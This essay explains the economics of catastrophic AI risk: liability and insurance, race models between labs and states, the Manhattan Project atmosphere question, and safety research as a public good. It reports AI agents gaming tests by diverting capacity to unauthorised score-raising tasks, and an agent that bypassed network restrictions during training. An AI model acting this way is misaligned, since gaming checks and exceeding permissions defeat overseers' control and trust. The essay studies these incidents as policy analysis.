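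A catastrophe that killed everyone, or destroyed the government that runs the courts, would leave nobody to sue or to enforce a judgment. The threat of damages is therefore strongest for accidents of moderate size and disappears for extinction. A developer that responded sensibly to this threat might even move effort away from preventing the rarest and worst failures, because fixing common ones would save it more in court. Having the state develop AI instead would not obviously help, since governments often have legal immunity.

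### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

An insurer that covers a developer's liability must price the risk in advance. If it charges less to developers that test more carefully, the premium gives them some of the incentive to take care that paying full damages would. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful a developer is, insurance removes the developer's remaining reason to take care.

Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to measure and independent enough that premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a single catastrophe could hit many policyholders at once. Insurers also have limited assets, so one that sold cover for a $5 trillion loss would be as unable to pay for it as the developer.

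The American nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover a plant for no more than $60 million, and companies would not build reactors without further protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million of government money per accident and limited total liability to the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor operators. As of 2024, operators had to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would owe up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

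The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care whether the others are safe, but damage above the limit is still an externality. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion, which was more than ten times what the American pool held. A pool for AI would also be harder to fund. The United States has more than 90 reactors, and most would keep earning money after an accident at one of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a disaster that ruined one might cause the share prices of all the others to collapse on the same day.

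### Proposals for AI liability and their critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that American courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that strict liability applies. He would also require developers to carry insurance. To address harms too large for any court to compensate, he proposed that courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, when a smaller accident of the same kind comes to trial. The added sum would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

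Suppose an accident did $50 million of damage, and the behaviour that caused it also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The court would add $5 billion, the expected cost of the disaster, so that the developer would pay for the risk even though the disaster never happened. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the plaintiff is alive to collect and the company is still solvent.

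Weil's method faces serious practical obstacles. Someone has to convince a court that the risk was one in a thousand. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be a hundred times the compensation. The method also needs a plaintiff. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of warning accident Weil has in mind, but its main victim chose not to sue.

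Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI risks, based his proposal in two 2024 papers on the nuclear scheme. He would make developers strictly liable up to a limit, require them to insure that amount, and have the government act as insurer of last resort for losses no private company can cover. Developers would pay the government a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. This resembles Pigou's remedy, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others, and it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. The fee is hard to set because the estimates vary so widely. For a $5 trillion loss, it would be $500 million at a probability of 0.01% and $4.75 trillion at 95%, and Growiec and Prettner's list of expert opinions includes probabilities below the first and above the second.

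Other writers want less liability. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that private bodies under government supervision certify frontier developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Such a scheme could set standards before anything goes wrong, which damages can't do. Outsiders would be more exposed if the certifiers were lax, but the protection would not obviously cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which no customer took part.

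Developers can charge for only some of the benefits of AI, so making them pay for every harm might lead them to build too little, or to leave the work to companies with less to lose.

### What investors' prices leave out

Losses that fall on a company itself do restrain it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that uses AI and chooses both how widely to deploy it, α, and how much to spend on security, d. The firm's expected loss from a breach is

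α / (α + d) × λαθ

where θ is the AI's capability and λ is how much damage a breach does. The fraction is the chance of a breach, which security spending lowers. The most profitable level of spending works out as d = α(√(λθ) − 1), if λθ is above 1. With λθ equal to 4, the firm spends one dollar on security for each unit of deployment. If the harm to outsiders made the full loss four times as large, the right amount would be three dollars.

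Choi also finds that when potential losses are high, a firm may deploy AI less widely as the technology becomes more capable, because a better system gets broader access and a breach does more damage. When a breach also harms others, society would want this restraint in more settings. In those additional settings, a firm that counts only its own losses keeps expanding deployment when it should cut back.

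In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could do better. He models an economy of many small firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its score, such as passing tests without writing working software. Pinter calls the unauthorised use diversion. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income.

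Price changes partly limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. This gives an agent that cares partly about profit more reason to do it. A higher chance of the common loss weakens this effect because it reduces the expected profit from useful work but does not affect the agent's score. In one numerical example, where the loss destroys 99% of income, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% or about 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect each other to do. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable.

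Next Pinter lets the owners choose how much capacity to install. They take into account that a common loss would hurt them, but each treats the probability of that loss as given, since one small firm barely affects it. When all of them expand, diversion and risk both rise. In his example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 in units of well-being and brings society a benefit of only 0.141. Owners install a total of 1 unit, but 0.86 would be best. A small cut by all firms together would make people better off, provided that the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong.

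The model also implies that high share prices for AI companies would not show whether investors think the risk is small. With the preferences that Pinter assumes, and for a given level of output, the price of a claim on future dividends does not depend on the chance of a catastrophe. Dividends would shrink in a catastrophe, but households would be poorer and would value each remaining dollar proportionately more, and the two effects cancel.

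The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors. Suppose the first makes software, the second makes devices, and buyers need both. More AI capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws the software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first sector and 0.25% in the second. Another unit of capacity in the second sector lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units and raises welfare, so the market builds too little there. Pinter then tested 27 variations in the strength of the agents' misplaced incentives. Expanding the second sector raised welfare in 25 of them but cut total diversion in only 14. The effect on total diversion disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other.

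This complicates a Pigouvian tax on computing capacity. In the example, a small tax on the first sector raises welfare, but a small tax on the second lowers it. The same small tax on both raises welfare in all 27 variants, which is a reason to prefer a general tax over trying to pick the right sector with poor data.

The analysis so far concerns how much AI capacity firms build, and an economy can have too much capacity without spending too little on safety. One extension of the model comes closer to alignment by letting owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. When every firm verifies more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. Without the common risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification. With it, they could buy too much or too little. But people would be better off if all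 firms moved a little money from capacity to verification. According to Pinter, the clearer failure is that firms spend too much on AI relative to what they spend on controlling it.

No one knows how large the problem is. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers, an exercise he treats as exploratory. Their 12 sets of answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3%. The models also supplied 36 more specific scenarios, two of which put the chance of loss at about 68% and 83%.

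### Developers would die too

If an AI catastrophe caused human extinction, the people who run AI companies would die too, so they seem to have a strong reason to prevent it even without a tax or lawsuit. Jones's result supports this up to a point, because even a selfish person in his baseline should give up a large part of their income to reduce a 1% risk of death.

A selfish employee of an AI developer, however, would count only the benefit to their own life. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each values their own life at $10 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $500 million to them in total. At the same value per life, it is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. Even if the employees valued their lives a hundred times as highly, the cut would be worth only $50 billion to them.

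The founders may also gain enormous wealth and a say in how the technology develops, so the risk can be worth taking for them even when it is not worth taking for people who face the same danger and gain much less. Some founders may also hope that advanced AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them.

Developers' beliefs about the size of the risk matter too. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to found a company to build it, so the people in charge tend to think the danger is small or that they can manage it. Amodei, for example, warns of serious danger but still builds frontier models. If he is wrong to think the risk is manageable, his fear of dying will not correct the mistake.

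In Pinter's model, the same households own the firms and suffer the common loss, yet they still install too much AI because no single owner's choice noticeably changes the danger. This argument is weaker for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and a large one can see that its decisions affect its own chance of survival. It would count the risk to itself, but still not the risk to everyone else.

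The objection is also weak for disasters that the developer's staff would survive, such as the internet-wide takeover that Amodei described. Organisations do not reliably protect even themselves. Choi cites an IBM survey in which 97% of the organisations that reported AI-related security incidents lacked proper controls on what their AI could access.

Fear of death should restrain a developer most when it thinks the danger is large and that holding back would prevent it. A developer that expects a rival to take the same risk a few months later has much less to gain from holding back, even if it cares only about staying alive.

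## Why competition between developers cuts safety further

A company with no rivals would still spend too little on safety, because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe (an externality). But it could test a model for as long as its owners thought worthwhile for their own protection, without being overtaken. With a rival six months behind, every extra month of testing lowers the leader's chance of finishing first and does nothing to make the rival's model safer. A race is competition in which arriving first is worth so much that each side gives up safety for speed. It can push developers into risks they dislike even when they consider only their own interests, which the externality alone cannot do.

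### Separating the race from the externality

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each force contributes in one scenario. Three companies ("labs") go through a period that starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. If all three choose 50%, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not treat them as estimates.

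A month's delay gives safety researchers another month to learn before each new level of capability. In the model, a lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the accumulated danger by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which owners discount later profits, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, the sum is about 8.3% a month. If the labs acted as one company, it would be 0.25%. The externality adds 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

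| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs competing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs deciding separately, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Competition and the externality amplify each other. Labs that competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research would spend 3.1% of their computing power on capability and leave a 33% risk. Removing competition first would close 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the externality would close 39%. Averaged over the two orders, competition explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

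Because Gan chose κ to make the labs settle on 50%, the calculation does not measure how strong the competition is. It shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to hurry if they knew that hurrying was so dangerous. If the three labs believed that full speed carried a risk below about 12%, they would go at least that fast with no prize at stake, so some apparent racing may simply be optimism about the risk. The common rule in the table is also best only for the labs' owners, and society would probably want a slower pace still.

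### How the number of firms matters

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. Each team gives up part of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left builds the AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. In this model, teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model and explains its idea of "enmity" between teams. Firms with little enmity would rather see a competitor win than risk a disaster. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued, without a formal model, that developers find it easier to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, share the gains and lose little if someone breaks the agreement.

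In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of doom rises.

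A small invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of all the resources that firms put into speed. If the winner put everything into safety, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 10%, and each tenth of its resources that it moved to speed adds 3 percentage points. A catastrophe costs every firm four times what winning would bring, whoever causes it. With n firms, no firm can gain by changing its plan when the chance of catastrophe is

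p = (0.1 + k) / (1 + k), where k = 0.2 × (n − 1)/n

The 0.2 is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the loss.

| Number of firms | Resources each puts into speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of winning (1 = the prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 10% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 27% | 18.2% | +0.09 |
| 3 | 35% | 20.6% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 39% | 21.7% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 46% | 23.7% | −0.19 |

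The lone firm is as careful as it can be, but it still goes ahead with a 10% risk to everyone else. With three firms, even the winner should expect to lose, because a 20.6% chance of losing four times the prize outweighs a 79.4% chance of winning it. No firm drops out, however, because if one quits and the other two carry on as before, it still faces the 20.6% risk and gives up its one-in-three chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a similar critical number of firms, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that since a catastrophe would hit them anyway, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

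The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources are dangerous. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can then increase safety as well as speed, but raises the risk when there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it where only a few firms compete. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

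A firm can also gain by binding itself to put less into speed. In the example with two firms, suppose one commits to putting only 10% of its resources into speed instead of 27%. The other firm's best reply is to cut back to about 18%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 18.2% to 14.5%. The first firm now wins only 36% of the time, but it is better off because a catastrophe is less likely. A promise would not be enough, because once its rival had slowed down, the first firm would gain by going back up to about 23%. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, since common rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

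The paper also finds that a cautious public project can reduce risk in some circumstances. Suppose a government replaces one of three private firms with a project that puts 10% of its resources into speed. The two remaining firms cut their own share from 35% to 29%, and the overall risk falls from 20.6% to 17.8%. If the project instead joins two private firms as a third competitor, the private firms speed up slightly, the public project finishes first only about one time in seven, and the risk falls only from 18.2% to 17.8%. Both results assume that officials would keep the project cautious, which their own incentives might not favour.

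Economists do not agree that more competitors always mean more danger. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two is the worst number. Here each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest, and the least restricted version determines whether a catastrophe happens. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is

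1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(α·π)]

where π now stands for the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α for how strongly an advantage decides the contest. If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost and α is 3, two players run a 6.7% risk and five run 4.5%. With α at 30, the risks are 42% and 32%. Among many rivals, a small advantage is less likely to settle who wins, so each player has less reason to take chances for it.

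The models differ because in Polborn's earlier one no developer has to divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Gan's results depend on a similar modelling choice. If adding a lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at a given pace, each lab races harder. If every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, though total risk still rose with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculated, which ran from one lab to five. In all three papers, two developers are more dangerous than one, but the effect of a fourth or fifth is much less certain.

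### When the rivals are states

Polborn's argument also applies when the competitors aren't seeking profit. The prize can be victory in a war, security or prestige. The player who values it most determines how much risk everyone takes, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than the most reckless competitor. If a government took over AI development from companies while a foreign rival was still racing, the pressure to cut safety would remain.

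The profit motive matters more for how developers can escape this competition. Companies can merge, share the winner's gains or accept rules from a government with authority over all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that either sharing the prize or making the developer pay for a catastrophe can remove the pressure to act too early. States have no government above them to enforce such an arrangement, and military superiority is hard to share.

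Tan's main model has two states, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Suppose success is worth $4 trillion to the first state and nothing to the other. Deployment costs $1 trillion, the AI works as intended with probability 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each state $20 trillion. A state that deploys should expect to lose $1.8 trillion (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1), but it should expect to lose $4 trillion (0.2 × 20) if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to $100 trillion makes both outcomes far worse, but deploying is still better by $2.2 trillion because the danger is the same whichever state goes first. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

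Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons give both sides more reason to wait. In Tan's race, a state's confidence in its own methods also strengthens its incentive to go first. If each state believes its own AI would work with probability 80% and its rival's with only 60%, the advantage of going first grows from $2.2 trillion to $6.2 trillion, and it grows further as the catastrophe gets larger. The people most worried about a disaster therefore have the most reason to hurry if they also think they are the most careful.

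The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if one's own state does not. If the rival would also wait, both could use the time for safety research, which raises the odds of success every month in Tan's formula. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that cooperation can be stable if states choose it before a race has begun and the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, by contrast, the states are already racing.

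Papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, look at what states know about each other. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied a race in which waiting allows more learning. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager studied states unsure of their rivals' strength. In such models, information can raise or lower safety. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, but one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may give up, which lets the leader be more careful.

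*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side does best if both hold back and races only for fear that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does best by racing while the other holds back. The argument starts from a belief held by supporters of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A rival that expected such an AI might attack before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would hold power that democratic institutions could hardly check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also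 objects to the prisoner's dilemma model, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Which description fits depends on how safe an unhurried project would be. If a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good, building is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe is below 20%. Suppose a hurried project carries a 25% risk and an unhurried one 10%. If two states would both have to hurry, each should prefer that neither builds. But if one stops, the other no longer has to hurry and can expect to gain by building alone, which brings the prisoner's dilemma back. So keeping both states from building requires inspection as well as goodwill. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful in 2026, when the most capable models are commercial products that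 companies train in ordinary data centres.

In other models, the answer depends on the conditions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sorts the possibilities by how far one state is ahead of the other, how likely a catastrophe is and how much the winner gains. In one of its four cases, a race is the only stable outcome, even though both states recognise that it will probably end in ruin. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but would end up sabotaging each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. These papers cannot settle how officials would behave, but a state project has faced a similar choice before.

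### The atmosphere and the atomic bomb

In 1942 physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans, which would have killed the winners of the war along with the losers. Polborn recounts the episode from participants' memoirs and later histories. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of human life. According to a later account, he said he would stop the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that a similar worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

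The episode counts in favour of state projects up to a point. The Americans believed that Germany might get the bomb first, but they still used some of their best physicists to check whether a bomb could set the air on fire. The leaders had no profits at stake, and they treated a tiny probability of catastrophe as a reason to stop. The work also held up. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it.

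The same report called for further work, though, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and by then the United States had already exploded several bombs. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could put the risk at slightly under three in a million, since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in its fuel would hardly react, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate for the first test might have been around 1%. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, and a risk of 1% means 23 million. The scientists who chose the limit did not consult any of the people at risk.

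Rivalry also explains less of the decision than it seems to, since a state programme can evidently continue after the race that started it ends. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first atomic test, and the Manhattan Project went ahead without its original rival, although the war with Japan continued.

The check also hardly slowed the project down, because a few physicists could do it with pen and paper while everyone else kept working. Alignment researchers have no comparable calculation, and studying how capable models behave takes months that a developer in a race is least able to spare.

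### What developers did under rivalry in 2026

Anthropic changed its own safety rules in the way one would expect from a company in a race. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten version, in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment, and the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

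In the months after the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced it had stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

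The companies' leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. After Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the companies already in front. A rule that slows everyone can make the industry safer and also keep newcomers behind.

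On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the month's main agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on pace. Gan's model suggests that a race could undo part of the benefit of requiring more safety work. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would put all the rest into capability, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

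Fudenberg and Koh offer an explanation for the pauses that does not require firms to have come to care more about safety. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety. Together they do better by holding back once racing brings a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, both hold back without any government involvement. In between, both may race or both may hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When one firm is ahead, it may pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Anthropic's new rule, under which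 it pauses only with a significant lead, is similar.

On this account, the Hugging Face attack could have slowed developers by making the danger look larger, and it came before most of the pauses. Tan's prediction that disasters short of extinction will fail to deter developers therefore looks too strong, at least for companies. But the pauses are weaker evidence that companies hold back for the public's sake. Most were short and followed faults in the company's own systems, which it had reason to fix anyway to avoid lawsuits, lost customers and more break-ins. Anthropic's six-week delay in November fits that explanation less well, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

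Whether competitors will follow is harder to predict. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that secretly keeps going can gain a large lead before anyone responds. Competitors can see that a company has postponed a release but cannot easily see which models it already uses internally.

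## Safety research as a public good

When a developer publishes a way to detect hidden goals in AI models, its competitors can use the method without paying for the work behind it. Companies may therefore do too little alignment research even if they are not racing each other and courts make every company pay for the harm its own models cause.

### Non-rival and non-excludable

A public good is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (non-payers are hard to keep out). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples. Fish in the open ocean are non-excludable but rival, since two boats can't catch the same fish. Academic journals are excludable but non-rival, since a publisher can lock out non-subscribers but one reader doesn't use up the article.

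A published alignment method is non-rival and non-excludable, but an unpublished one is only non-rival, since the company can keep it secret. The labor and computers used to produce the method are private goods. For example, an engineer who works for Anthropic is not available to a government laboratory.

A charge, such as a tax or damages, addresses the harm that building a dangerous model does to outsiders, but safety research calls for a subsidy because it benefits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains weak incentives for safety research mainly by the harm, but even a perfect charge would leave part of the problem in place. Suppose three developers had to pay in full for any damage they did, and a new method would save each of them $50 million in expected damages. A developer deciding whether to fund work on the method would count its own $50 million but not the $100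 million its competitors would save, unless it could sell them the method.

### Adding up what everyone would pay

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. Someone buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to them alone. With a public good, everyone benefits from the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should keep buying until

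MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MBᵢ is what one more unit is worth to person i and MC is what that unit costs.

A $100 million project to develop a reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems might be worth $30 million to each of three laboratories and $900 million to the public, which would be safer. The total benefit would be $990 million, almost ten times the cost. Yet no laboratory would fund the project alone, because it would lose $70 million. If all three shared the cost, they would still lose $10 million between them. A laboratory that patented the test and charged the other two the full $30 million each would also lose $10 million. It could not collect any of the public's $900 million, because nobody can sell protection from an AI catastrophe to one household and withhold it from the neighbors.

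If each further project of the same size were worth half as much as the one before, society should pay for four, though the laboratories would not pay for any. The fourth would produce about $124 million in benefits, which is more than it would cost, and the fifth only $62 million, which is less.

A government can pay for safety research by taxing everyone who benefits. A budget of $100 million comes to about 29 cents for each of 340 million Americans. But Samuelson noticed that the government has to know what the good is worth to people, and they have reason to understate it if their tax depends on their answer. Charles Jones's method partly avoids this problem by inferring the value of safety from what people already pay to avoid other dangers.

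### Research that companies don't fund

Economists had applied the same reasoning to research by 1959, when Richard Nelson argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" that a company can seldom use most of what its basic research discovers. Nobody knows beforehand where a discovery will be useful, and it is often in an industry outside the company's own. He expected companies with many product lines to fund more basic research because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery.

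Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Letting one more person use it costs nothing, so any price above zero excludes people who could have benefited. Patents reward inventors by restricting use, which is a poor arrangement for inventions that prevent disasters.

One company's research and development (R&D) can help others that work on similar technology and hurt others that sell to the same customers. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, separated the two effects using data on 1,985 American companies. They used patents to see which companies worked on similar technologies, and sales to see which ones competed. They estimated that an extra dollar of R&D returns 14% to the company that spends it and 58% to society.

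A company can profit from research by taking customers from its competitors, which economists call business stealing. These profits don't make society richer, so an industry with a lot of business stealing might do too much research instead of too little. Lucking and colleagues found that the benefits of research to other companies were larger than their losses from business stealing.

Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that earlier studies mishandled business stealing, mainly by crediting the innovator with all the sales its competitors lose. Using the same estimates of how knowledge spreads, he puts the social return on patenting companies' R&D at 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 under the older method. But the result depends heavily on the spread of knowledge. Without it, almost all R&D by companies with less than 5% of their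 market would return less than it costs society, because these companies draw workers away from larger competitors whose output is worth more at the margin.

Another approach compares a whole country's economic growth with its spending on innovation. Benjamin Jones and Summers (2020) used it to conclude that the benefits are many times the cost, even on cautious assumptions. One cautious version returns $5.30 for each dollar spent, or 27% a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020).

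These figures describe R&D in general, most of which aims at better products. The shortfall is probably worse for alignment research, because business stealing mainly encourages companies to fund product research. A model that writes better code takes customers from competitors, so a company gains more from it than the new value it creates. Companies don't have this incentive to find better ways to predict how a much more capable model would behave. Even an industry that spends too much on research overall could therefore spend too little on alignment research.

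Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, makes a similar argument in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He divides the stock of knowledge into dangerous capability, A, and defensive capacity, D, and assumes that the risk of extinction rises with A and falls with D. Companies and states gain profits or strategic advantage from A, whereas much of the benefit of D goes to competitors and future generations. He therefore thinks the problem lies more in which innovations an economy produces than in how many.

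### Alignment that customers pay for

Early in 2022 OpenAI showed that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, now the usual way to reduce a chatbot's unwanted answers, also improved its product. People preferred the answers of a model that Long Ouyang and colleagues had trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to pay for this work. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year, and its competitors adopted the method too.

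A model that ignores instructions or fakes its results is a bad product, and a developer that fixes the fault can sell a better one. This is the best evidence that the market already pays for alignment. The argument works for faults that customers notice quickly and can trace to the model, but much less well for rare ones. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance, on each task, of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5,000 a task, probably far more than the customer pays. Yet a customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year has only a one-in-a-million annual chance of seeing the fault, and so has no reason to choose a different supplier.

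It is even harder to sell a remedy for faults that will appear only in more capable models. No customer has one of those models yet, and by the time they exist, another company may be selling them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the question of how much AI safety research is exploratory work of this kind, with large upfront costs and widespread benefits. It leaves open the right mix of exploratory and incremental work, but predicts that companies will supply too little exploratory work and calls public grants essential.

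It also suggests requiring developers to insure through a company they own together. As in the reactor operators' pool, members would share each other's losses, so the insurer would have reason to fund research that made all of them safer. In the example above, the insurer would count the three laboratories' combined $90 million, which is still less than the project's $100 million cost. It would pay for the project only if the law made its members liable for more of the harm to the public.

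### A model of the market for safe products

Even where customers do pay for safety, they may pay the wrong company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build competing products on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider can do extra safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can do more on its own data, which helps only that agency.

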